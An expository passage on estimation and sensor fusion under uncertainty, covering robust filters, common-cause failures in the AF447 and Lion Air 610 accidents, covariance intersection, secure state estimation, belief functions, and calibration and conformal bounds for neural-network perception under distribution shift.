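Recent experiments give some idea of how much these methods help, and how much they hurt when nothing is wrong. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests estimators on a small linear system with two hidden quantities. The researchers designed each estimator from 40 samples of past noise and tested it on 10,000 new samples, repeating this with 20 separate data sets. Their own method uses *Sinkhorn distance*, a variant of Wasserstein distance that favours smooth distributions. Under an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the worst distribution consists of isolated points, which they consider unrealistic and too pessimistic.

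The table shows the mean squared error over a five-step run. In the heavy-tailed case, most errors were tiny, a few were much larger, and successive errors were strongly correlated.

| Estimator | Gaussian noise | Heavy-tailed noise | Heavy-tailed noise, wrong motion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman-type, true noise variances | 5.81 | – | – |
| Kalman-type, estimated variances | 6.31 | 8.57 | 10.56 |
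| H-infinity | 6.44 | 12.20 | 16.53 |
| Wasserstein ball | 6.22 | 6.45 | 7.48 |
| Sinkhorn ball | 6.11 | 6.13 | 7.06 |

With Gaussian noise and the correct variances, the ordinary estimator was the best. The robust ones had errors 5–11% higher over five steps and 15–25% higher over ten. But the ordinary estimator lost this advantage over the two distributionally robust ones when it had to estimate the variances from 40 samples, and it did much worse than they did under heavy-tailed noise. The H-infinity estimator was the worst in every column. These results probably overstate the distributionally robust estimators' performance somewhat, because Feng and colleagues searched for the best-performing radius and the ordinary estimator had no comparable setting to tune. Their method can also handle noise correlated over time, because its ball covers the noise of a whole run and not just one step,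 but it doesn't yet work as a filter that runs indefinitely.

Yi and Zorzi tested filters on a mass attached to a spring. The filters modelled the friction slightly wrongly, and the position sensor had one of four faults. They ran 1,000 trials with each fault. The robust unscented filter in the table below is theirs. The *correntropy* filter is an existing filter that resists outliers, and the table gives its best result over eight settings.

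| Sensor fault | Ordinary unscented filter | Robust, radius 0.03 | Robust, radius 0.3 | Correntropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.5 m | 3.95 | 2.44 | 4.00 | 10.19 |
| 20% of readings lose the signal | 5.68 | 3.53 | 4.40 | 10.64 |
| 10% outliers | 4.14 | 1.74 | 2.83 | 10.51 |
| Dead zone near zero | 3.74 | 1.60 | 2.78 | 9.54 |

A moderate radius reduced the mean squared error by 38–58%. At the largest radius, the robust filter did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the sensor had an offset, an exception to the paper's claim that its filters did better at every radius. The correntropy filter did much worse than the ordinary filter throughout, even with outliers, though these were mild (five times the normal variance).

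A robust version of the extended Kalman filter was erratic. With the offset, its error was 110 at a radius of 0.03 and 3.8 at 0.05, compared with 8.6 for the ordinary extended filter. Yi and Zorzi attribute this to a few trials in which the estimated speed came close to zero, where friction changes abruptly and a straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate. Robustness to noise helps little if the filter approximates the motion badly. The experiment is also of little use for understanding the rangefinder's problem, because the random noise was not much stronger than the filters assumed in any of the four cases.

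Jang and colleagues tested filters by having a simulated robot act on their output as it drove past an obstacle to a goal. The robot measured its distances to three radio beacons and its own heading, and kept a safety margin of 1.645 times the position uncertainty the filter reported. One ordinary filter assumed only an eighth of the true noise variance for distances and a quarter for heading. Over 100 runs, the robot collided 77% of the time with that filter, 43% with another ordinary filter given the true noise levels, and 1% with the robust filter.

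The filter with the 43% result had correct noise figures but still gave the robot too small a margin. This may be partly because its straight-line approximations left some error out of the reported variance. The robust filter reported more uncertainty and so kept the robot further from the obstacle. Jang and colleagues did not test an ordinary filter with a larger multiplier, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better estimates and how much from the wider margin.

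They also replayed recorded pedestrian movements and had the robot drive among them. Over 50 runs, the robot collided every time when using either ordinary filter and 66% of the time when using the robust one. In that test the robot also relied on a neural network to predict where the pedestrians would go, and its safety margin covered only uncertainty about its own position.

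## Combining sensors of uncertain reliability and unknown dependence

A designer who doesn't trust one sensor will usually add another, but the second helps less if the two tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose the delivery robot has two detectors, each of which misses 10% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of obstacles. But if one obstacle in 100 is a thin wire that neither can detect, and their other misses are independent, both miss 1.8%, although each detector still misses 10% on its own. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single cause, such as the thin wire, makes both detectors fail.

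| Detectors | All miss, independent errors | All miss, 1 in 100 obstacles invisible to every detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

No number of extra detectors of the same kind can bring the miss rate below 1%. Whether the detectors' errors are independent can also change the robot's decision. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1,000, waiting has a loss of 5, and both detectors report "clear". The expected loss of crossing is 3.1 if the errors are independent, so the robot should cross, but it rises to 5.6 with the wires, so the robot should wait.

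Averaging has a similar limit. If *n* rangefinders each have an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.3, the variance never falls below 0.3σ², so any number of these rangefinders is worth at most 3.3 independent ones.

Engineers can measure some of this dependence by testing the detectors together. If two detectors face the same 1,000 obstacles and both miss the same 18, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the joint miss rate is about 1.1–2.8%. The engineers can then treat the pair as a single sensor with a miss rate in that range, without assuming independence. If the test had included no wires, though, they would probably have counted about eight joint misses and found nothing wrong.

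### Three airspeed probes in the same ice

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the airflow and measure its pressure. Each probe had its own heater control and supplied its own speed calculation, which protected the aircraft against a broken heater or a failed computer. But all three probes flew through the same cloud, where ice crystals probably collected in them faster than the heaters could melt the ice. The three measured speeds started dropping within about four seconds of one another.

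The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two then disagreed, the computers rejected both. They also checked for a drop of more than 30 knots within one second. The median is wrong when two of the three speeds are wrong in the same direction, so checking for sudden changes is a useful addition to voting.

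The monitoring detected the fault, but for a time the aircraft had no reliable airspeed reading. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. The first loss of correct airspeed readings lasted about a minute at most. The crew's control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall also helped cause the accident.

The aircraft's stall warning relied on other sensors, which measured the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These sensors were physically separate from the Pitot probes, but the software treated their readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. Later in the flight, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, the measured speeds became invalid, and the stall warning stopped. It started again after the pilot lowered the nose and the speeds became valid. Using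 different kinds of sensors is a good defence against a common cause of failure, but software can make those sensors depend on each other.

### One sensor behind several alarms

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automatic function called MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off the coast of Indonesia. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS was using the left sensor and repeatedly moved the tail surface to push the nose down. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor.

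Comparing two sensors can show that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. On the 737 MAX, a comparison would have revealed the 21-degree difference, and MCAS could then have stopped acting on either reading. The aircraft already carried the second sensor needed for this check. More Pitot probes of the same kind, however, would probably not have helped the A330.

Boeing's safety analysis treated the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor and a false reading from the other as independent events, and rated the combination as beyond "extremely improbable". But KNKT points out that MCAS needed only one false reading to cause trouble. Boeing had also classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a category that did not require a fault-tree analysis, which traces how individual failures could lead to an accident. Boeing reported 25 activations of the stall warning over 17 years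 and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per ten million hours. Angle-of-attack sensor failures caused most of them.

The false reading also activated the stall warning and produced wrong speed and altitude displays on the captain's side. These symptoms could look like several faults, although they all came from one sensor. A system that combines alarms can also mistake one fault for several if it counts each alarm as independent evidence. KNKT lists the March 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 as a similar occurrence. That aircraft was also a 737 MAX, and one of its angle-of-attack readings went wrong shortly after take-off.

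### When the correlation is unknown

Estimates can depend on each other even if the original sensor errors were independent. Suppose robots A and B are tracking the same cyclist. A sends its estimate to B, which later sends it back. If A treats the returned estimate as new evidence, it will reduce the variance of its estimate from 1 to 0.5, although neither robot has taken another measurement. In a large network, recording the source of every piece of information soon becomes impractical.

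In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method called *covariance intersection*, which combines two estimates without knowing the correlation between their errors. Call the estimates *a* and *b*, and let *A* and *B* be their covariance matrices, which contain the error variance in each direction and the covariances between directions. If the errors are independent, the combined covariance *P* satisfies *P*⁻¹ = *A*⁻¹ + *B*⁻¹. Covariance intersection instead uses weights that add up to one:

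$$P^{-1} = \omega A^{-1} + (1-\omega)B^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = P\left(\omega A^{-1}a + (1-\omega)B^{-1}b\right)$$

The designer picks ω between 0 and 1, usually to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible.

Suppose the robots see the cyclist from directions at right angles, and each measures distance along its line of sight better than position to the side. One estimate has variances of 1 and 4 m² on the two axes, and the other has variances of 4 and 1 m². On either axis, the two rules give

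$$\text{independent: } \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{4}} = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{cautious, } \omega = \tfrac{1}{2}: \ \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8}} = 1.6$$

With equal weights, both rules place the cyclist at the same point and differ only in their error estimates. A robot that keeps a margin of two standard deviations would leave 2.5 m under the rule with the larger estimate, instead of 1.8 m under the other.

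The larger figure, 1.6, is the lowest safe variance here. On each axis, the combined error is 0.8 times the better robot's error plus 0.2 times the other's. Its variance is 0.8 if the errors are independent and 1.44 if they are perfectly correlated. But in a diagonal direction, the worst possible correlation gives a variance of exactly 1.6.

Covariance intersection never understates the error in the combined estimate, whatever the correlation, provided that neither *A* nor *B* understates its own error. It can't correct a sensor that is 21 degrees out and reports a small variance.

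The method also gains nothing from a second estimate of a single quantity. If two rangefinders measure the same distance with variances of 1 and 4, the best choice is to put all the weight on the first and report a variance of 1. The second might help, but the designer can't guarantee an improvement without any information about how the two errors are correlated. The method did gain accuracy in the cyclist example because each robot was more accurate on a different axis.

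A designer who knows part of the dependence can use a variant, *split covariance intersection*, to get a lower variance. Suppose two rangefinders each have an error variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from independent electronic noise and 0.2 from weather that may affect both. Averaging halves the independent part but may not reduce the rest, so the combined variance under this method is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for full independence and 1 under ordinary covariance intersection.

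### When some sensors are faulty

Sometimes most sensors work well and a few are badly wrong, but nobody knows which. Suppose five rangefinders measure the distance to a wall and return 19.9, 20.1, 20.3, 35 and 36 m. The mean is 26.3 m, which is far from every reading. The median is 20.3 m, which is close to the three readings that roughly agree.

If fewer than half the readings are faulty, the median lies between the lowest and highest correct readings. The faulty readings can still shift it within that range, here from 20.1 m, the median of the three correct readings, to 20.3 m. A third faulty reading, say 34 m in place of 20.3 m, would move the median to 34 m. The median also wastes some information when every sensor works. With five independent readings and Gaussian noise, its error variance is about 43% higher than the mean's.

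Many systems need to estimate something that no single sensor measures fully. *Secure state estimation*, a branch of control engineering, covers this case and allows for an attacker who can make a corrupted sensor report anything. Engineers call a state *observable* if sensor readings over time, together with a correct model of motion, are enough to determine it. Without noise, the general condition is:

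*A system can always recover its state with up to s corrupted sensors if, and only if, the state remains observable after removing any 2s sensors.*

An example with four rangefinders shows why removing only *s* sensors isn't enough. Suppose up to two may be corrupted, and two read 20 m while the other two read 35 m. The true distance could be 20 m or 35 m, depending on which pair is corrupted. Each sensor is corrupted under one of these explanations, so there is no remaining sensor we can use to choose between them.

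The same argument works for any system. Suppose removing some 2*s* sensors leaves a set that can't distinguish between two possible states. An attacker can then make *s* of the removed sensors report what they would in one state, while the other *s* report what they would in the other. The readings would be the same whichever state was true. Conversely, suppose the remaining sensors always determine the state, whichever 2*s* are removed. If two explanations of the readings each treat at most *s* sensors as compromised, then all but at most 2*s* sensors are correct under both. Those sensors determine the state, so both explanations must give the same one.

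If every sensor measures the same quantity directly, the condition is that a majority must be uncorrupted, so tolerating *s* corrupted sensors takes at least 2*s* + 1 sensors. If they measure different quantities, what they measure matters as well as how many there are. Suppose a robot has three sensors for its position along a corridor and two for its speed. It can tolerate one corrupted sensor, since at least one position sensor remains after removing any two. It can't tolerate two, because removing four might leave only a speed sensor, and the robot's starting position can't be worked out from its speed. With five position sensors instead, it could tolerate two.

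To detect corruption without identifying the true state, a system needs only to remain observable after removing any *s* sensors. This is why a system with two angle-of-attack sensors can detect one fault but can't correct it.

The condition doesn't provide a quick way to calculate the estimate. A simple algorithm tries every group of *s* sensors that might be corrupted and checks whether the rest agree. With 20 sensors and five possibly corrupted, there are 15,504 groups. Real sensors are also noisy, so an attacker can shift the estimate by an amount that noise could explain.

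The designer must also choose *s*, and common causes affect this choice too. If ice can block three probes together, *s* is at least 3, and the system needs seven direct measurements of speed. The four extra measurements have to come from sensors that ice doesn't affect, because ice could block all seven probes if they were identical.

### When a source's reliability is uncertain

A sensor's report may be unreliable even when the sensor is not plainly faulty. *Belief functions* can represent this possibility without specifying what is true if the report is unreliable. Arthur Dempster developed the basic ideas in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended them in a 1976 book.

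A belief function distributes a total weight of 1, called *mass*, over sets of states. If a detector reports "blocked" and the designer considers the report 80% reliable, 0.8 of the mass goes to "blocked". The other 0.2 goes to the set "blocked or clear", because an unreliable report says nothing about the crossing. An ordinary probability distribution would have to divide that 0.2 between the two states. If *w* is the mass function, the *belief* and *plausibility* of a set of states *X* are

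$$\text{Bel}(X) = \sum_{Y \subseteq X} w(Y), \qquad \text{Pl}(X) = \sum_{Y \cap X \neq \emptyset} w(Y)$$

The belief in *X* is the total mass that supports it, and the plausibility of *X* is the total mass that doesn't contradict it. Here "blocked" has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, while "clear" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

**Dempster's rule** combines two independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and gives the product to the states the two sets share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict, *K*, and rescales what is left:

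$$w(X) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{Y \cap Z = X} w_1(Y)\,w_2(Z), \qquad K = \sum_{Y \cap Z = \emptyset} w_1(Y)\,w_2(Z)$$

Under Dempster's rule, two independent reports of "blocked", each 80% reliable, give "blocked" a mass of 0.96, because the chance that both are unreliable is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the second report only repeats the first, 0.96 is too high. The rule therefore requires the reports to be independent, an assumption that covariance intersection was designed to avoid.

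Radzvilas and colleagues cite a proof that, given the same starting beliefs and evidence, this theory's bounds are never wider than those from updating a set of probabilities with the generalised Bayes rule. Narrower bounds aren't necessarily more accurate, as shown by the results of Dempster's rule for the robot's original detector.

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In a version adapted to robotics, two diagnostic programs assess why a robot has stopped unexpectedly. One gives a mass of 0.99 to a motor fault and 0.01 to a flat battery. The other gives 0.99 to a brake fault and 0.01 to a flat battery. The battery is the only cause to which both programs give any mass. The product of those two masses is 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. After rescaling, the rule gives the battery a mass of 1, although each program gave it only 0.01.

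Shafer's remedy is *discounting*. If a source is unreliable with probability α, the designer multiplies all its masses by 1 − α and assigns the remaining α to the set of all possible causes. Discounting gives the following results for Zadeh's example.

| Discount for each source | Motor | Brake | Battery | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.0005 |
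| 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.008 | 0.176 |

Even a discount of one in a thousand removes the strange result. The mass assigned to the battery hardly changes as the discount varies from 10% to 30%, so a designer who knows only that the right discount for the programs lies in that range can still treat the battery as an unlikely cause.

Defenders of Dempster's rule say that its original answer was correct for the inputs. The first program gave the brake no mass and the second gave the motor none, so each ruled out the cause the other rated most likely. If both programs are completely reliable, only the battery is left. The product rule that Ristic and colleagues give for combining ordinary probabilities from independent sources also makes the battery certain. On this view, the mistake was to trust both sources completely when at least one should have left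 room for error.

Critics answer that a conflict of 0.9999 is strong evidence that a source is unreliable, and that the rule discards this evidence. The final mass of 1 is the same as if the two programs had fully agreed. Discounting helps, but the designer has to choose the discount rate before seeing the conflict, or adjust it afterwards by some other rule. Ronald Yager proposed assigning the conflicting mass to the set of all causes instead. In Zadeh's example, this leaves 0.9999 of the mass uncommitted and only 0.0001 on the battery. With three or more sources, however, the result can depend on the order in which the system combines them.

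The critics' point matters more to an engineer because an engineer's sources are never perfectly reliable, though the defenders are right about the logic. A system that uses Dempster's rule should at least discount every source and report *K* with the result. *K* in Zadeh's example is still 0.81 after a 10% discount, which is a good reason to inspect the robot before replacing any parts.

### Choosing a method

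These methods solve different problems, and a system may need more than one. For example, covariance intersection won't detect a broken sensor, and the median won't help if most of the sensors share a fault. When several sensors watch the same scene, the designer may be able to estimate their error rates from their pattern of agreement, but this usually requires their errors to be independent.

| What is unknown | Method that fits | What it costs |
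|---|---|---|
| Whether detectors miss the same obstacles | Test them together and use the range for their joint miss rate | Many joint trials; causes absent from the test remain hidden |
| Whether one cause could disable every sensor | Add a different kind of sensor, and check that the software doesn't link them | Extra equipment, and a fallback for when all speeds or distances are lost |
| The correlation between two estimates | Covariance intersection | Twice the reported variance in the cyclist example; no gain for a single quantity |
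| Which of several similar sensors are faulty | Median | At least 2*s* + 1 sensors; 43% more error variance with five healthy ones |
| Which of several different sensors are corrupted | Secure state estimation | Observability after removing any 2*s*; a search that can grow very quickly |
| How far to trust each source | Belief functions with discounting | A discount rate that someone must justify; independent sources for Dempster's rule |

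## Bounding the errors of learned perception under distribution shift

On many robots, a neural network turns each camera image into a reading, such as a distance or "blocked", and the designer can treat the camera and the network together as one sensor. This sensor's errors depend on the network's training images. If none of them showed snow, the sensor might place a cyclist to within 20 cm in daylight but be wrong by 10 m in snow.

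Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write this dependence as a formula. For a robot in state *x*, which here means its position and angle, they assume

$$\text{error at } x \;\le\; L\rho + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N_\rho(x)}}$$

where *N*ᵨ(*x*) is the number of training images from states within a distance ρ of *x*, and *L* and σ are constants of the learning method. If *L*ρ is 0.1 m and σ is 1 m, 100 nearby images give a bound of 0.2 m, 25 give 0.3 m, and none give no bound at all. Dean and colleagues justify the formula for one family of simple regression methods, and say that research on learning rarely provides bounds for individual states. The formula also counts only nearby states, so it can't allow for snow. With a deep network, a designer usually has to measure the errors instead.

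### Why a network's confidence is not a reliability range

A network that classifies images gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. It is tempting to use that number as the reliability of the reading. This works only if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure calibration, testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions *n_b* in each bin:

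$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose the robot's network outputs "clear" with 97% confidence. If the network is calibrated, crossing has an expected loss of 3, against 5 for waiting, so the robot should cross. If fog has cut the accuracy of such predictions to 80%, the confidence may still be 97%, but crossing has an expected loss of 20.

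A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a network's reports are useful. If 80% of crossings were clear, a network that reported "clear" with 80% confidence at every crossing would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help distinguish clear crossings from blocked ones.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They distorted two standard sets of photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The table gives the median calibration error over all distorted versions. *Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw scores by a constant fitted on ordinary images. The *ensemble* averages the probabilities from ten networks with different random starting points.

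| Photographs | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |

Ensembles did best, but every method's calibration worsened as the distortion grew stronger. On a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, even the ensemble's calibration error was at least 0.11.

Recent models can still fail badly under distribution shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a satellite or aerial picture into a list of numbers for a simple classifier. On clean images, accuracy averaged 84% and the calibration error was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and the calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because the classifiers were overconfident. Complete cloud cover may leave too little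 visible for anyone to classify the image, but a calibrated model would then report low confidence.

The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling changed the average error of the satellite-trained encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 under moderate cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions helps on clean images, but it gained almost nothing under heavy distortion because so many wrong predictions were confident. Picking the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not solve the problem either, because the encoders' ranking on clean images had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking under moderate cloud, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

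Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report a seemingly opposite result. Three recent image models were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. On ImageNet-V2, a shifted version of the usual test photographs, the recent models' calibration errors fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while those of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

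The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hekler and colleagues found that distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both older and recent models. The recent models started out underconfident, so this rise partly offset their initial error. Recalibrating on ordinary images can undo that offset. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on those images to 0.016, but it raised the error of EVA, another recent model, by 0.034 under the most severe distortions.

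Simulated cloud and blur may also differ from the changes a robot meets. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 420 classifiers, trained for eight tasks, under real shifts such as new medical scanners and new locations. The best approach overall was to fine-tune several *foundation models* (large networks already trained on broad collections of images) for the task, calibrate each one and then average their predictions. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten, helped single networks but often made ensembles worse. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images.

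These methods are worth using, but they only reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a designer who needs a limit on the error has to get it another way.

### A bound from past errors

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, builds a bound from a network's measured errors. Suppose the network estimates the distance to a cyclist, and the designer will accept a bound that fails a fraction α of the time. The procedure is:

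1. Finish training the network and make no further changes to it.
2. Collect *n* new images with known true distances, and calculate the size of the network's error on each.
3. Sort these calibration errors and take the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, report each estimate plus or minus that error.

With 999 calibration errors and α = 0.1, *k* is 900. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest and therefore within the bound. If the 900th smallest calibration error is 0.8 m, an estimate of 10 m becomes a range of 9.2–10.8 m. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution, but a poor network gets a wide range.

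For a network that chooses between labels, the error in step 2 can be one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. The result is a set of labels, and the robot could cross when the set contains only "clear" and wait when it also contains "blocked".

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 errors in the calibration set, the true coverage of a particular bound will usually be between 88% and 92%, and with 99 it could easily be from 83% to 95%. The 90% is also an average over conditions. If five-sixths of the images are taken in daylight and the bound holds for 96% of those, it could hold for only 60% of the images taken at dusk and still reach 90% overall. A robot that moved to an evening shift would then have 60% coverage. The designer can calibrate separately for each condition the robot can recognise, but needs enough images from each.

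### Conformal bounds when conditions change

If the designer assumes that the new conditions differ from the old by at most 0.05 in total variation, the probability of any event, including "the error is within the bound", can fall by at most 0.05. To keep 90% coverage, the designer aims for 95% on the calibration data and uses the 950th smallest error as the bound, which might be 1.1 m instead of 0.8 m.

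This remedy works only for small shifts. At a distance of 0.1, the designer would need the 1,000th smallest of 999 errors, which doesn't exist, so there is no finite bound. Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that weather could quickly push the distance past that limit. A correct prediction is also an event, so the average distance between clean and distorted data must be at least as large as the average fall in accuracy.

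| Images | Average accuracy | Smallest possible distance from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | – |
| Moderate motion blur | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Moderate cloud | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Moderate sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Even moderate blur is well above 0.1. An allowance of 0.05 suits a change that affects few images, such as an untested kind of obstacle that appears in up to one in 20, but it does not protect against a change that affects every image.

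**Weighted conformal prediction**, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019, handles a known change in how often each kind of image occurs. Suppose 799 of the calibration images are from daylight and 200 from dusk, but the robot will now work half its time at dusk. Each daylight error gets a weight of about 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each dusk error a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The bound is the smallest *q* for which

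$$\sum_{i\,:\,e_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i} w_i + w_{\text{new}}\Big)$$

where *eᵢ* are the calibration errors, *wᵢ* their weights and *w*_new the weight of the new image. The price is a less precise bound, because the 999 weighted errors are worth only about 640 unweighted ones.

To estimate the weights, the designer needs new images but not their true distances. The method assumes that the network is as accurate on a given kind of image as it was before. If the calibration set contains no images of snow, the method can't bound the network's errors in snow, because there are no such images to weight. The kind of image is easy to define when it means only daylight or dusk, but hard to define when it depends on a million pixels. In that case a second network usually has to estimate the weights, and its estimates may be wrong.

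**Adaptive conformal prediction**, from Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the failure rate it aims for after every reading:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here miss*ₜ* is 1 if the true distance was outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one reading in ten is a miss. If α*ₜ* starts at 0.1, eleven misses in a row raise the bound to the largest of the 999 calibration errors, and a twelfth removes the bound.

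In this example, the miss rate over *T* readings will be within (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*) of 10%, whatever the sequence of errors. That margin is less than one percentage point after 10,000 readings but nine points after 1,000, which is too wide to be much of a guarantee.

The guarantee requires the system to learn the true value after each reading. A robot can do this for a cyclist who comes within range of an accurate short-range laser a second later. It can't do this for a crossing it decided not to use, and if it learns the truth only about the cyclists it approaches, the update may be tuned to those alone. The guarantee also applies only over the long run. A robot could have all of its 1,000 misses during one foggy week and still meet the 10% target over 10,000 readings.

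### Networks that output a set of probabilities

Some networks return a credal set instead of a single distribution. According to Chau and colleagues, designers typically build the set from several predictors. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of an obstacle at the same crossing as 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8%. An ordinary ensemble averages these to 4%, so crossing has an expected loss of 4 and the robot crosses. A credal ensemble keeps the range of 1–8%, so the worst expected loss is 8 and the robot waits under the minimax rule.

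The set can also come from within the model. *Credal Bayesian deep learning*, which Michele Caprio and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with several priors over the network's weights and several models of the data. With three priors and two data models, for example, it approximates Bayes' rule for each of the six combinations. The credal set contains the six resulting predictions and all mixtures of them. The system can then report a region that has, for instance, at least 95% probability under every member of the set. Caprio and colleagues found that the method did better than an ensemble of ordinary Bayesian networks at predicting vehicle motion and at modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas.

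*Interval networks* replace each weight with a range of values. If an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, the product is between 0.6 and 1.0, and the network carries such ranges through every layer to the output. The ranges can grow quickly with depth, and they represent uncertainty about the weights but not about outside conditions such as the weather.

In 2024, Kaizheng Wang and colleagues proposed another design, in which a network learns to output a lower and an upper probability for each class. Part of the training loss counts only the examples on which the network does worst, to imitate a shift towards difficult images. They then average the intervals from several such networks. They report higher accuracy, lower calibration error and better separation of familiar images from unfamiliar or corrupted ones than with ordinary ensembles. This separation requires the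 measured uncertainty to be larger overall on the unfamiliar images, so the intervals did tend to widen under shift.

To reject uncertain cases, a system needs to measure a set's size as a number. One measure from Chau and colleagues amounts to the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. For the five networks at the crossing, that gap is 0.07. With 1,000 classes there are too many events to check, so they also derive an upper limit on this gap that is quick to compute. Their measures did well in tests where a classifier could decline to answer, particularly when there were many classes.

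However, the set may not widen enough, because its width reflects how much the predictors disagree, and they may all make the same mistake. If none of the five networks was trained on examples of glass doors, they might all put the chance of an obstacle between 1% and 2%, and the set would be narrowest where the robot is in most danger. This is another common-cause failure, caused by shared training data.

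Ordinary ensembles give some idea of how much independence matters. The ensembles that did so well in tests by Ovadia and colleagues consisted of ten separately trained networks. Lehmann and colleagues tested ensembles of several classifiers that shared one encoder, and these helped much less. With the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble reduced calibration error by 0.026 under moderate cloud but increased it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. A credal set made from the same classifiers would also miss whatever the encoder missed.

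Credal networks therefore seem more useful for warning that a prediction may be unreliable than for bounding its error. A designer who needs a stated coverage can apply conformal calibration to their output, as with any other network, under the same assumptions about the conditions.

### Training for the worst case

Instead of measuring the damage from a shift, a designer can try to reduce it during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. *Distributionally robust training* minimises the worst average over a ball of distributions around them:

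$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\,:\,D(Q,P)\le r} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss of network } \theta]$$

*P* is the training distribution, θ the network's weights, and *r* the radius. If *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst distribution contains the same training examples with more weight on those the network gets wrong.

Weihua Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for classification, training against the worst nearby distribution can yield the same classifier as ordinary training. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 10% of the training distribution and another on 12%. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the worst distribution raises the first error rate to 15% and the second to 17%. The order stays the same because, when examples can be reweighted freely within the radius, the worst-case error depends only on the radius and the original error rate. The classifier with the lowest worst-case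 error is therefore the one with the lowest error on the training distribution. Hu and colleagues extend the result, under further conditions, to the smooth losses used to train networks.

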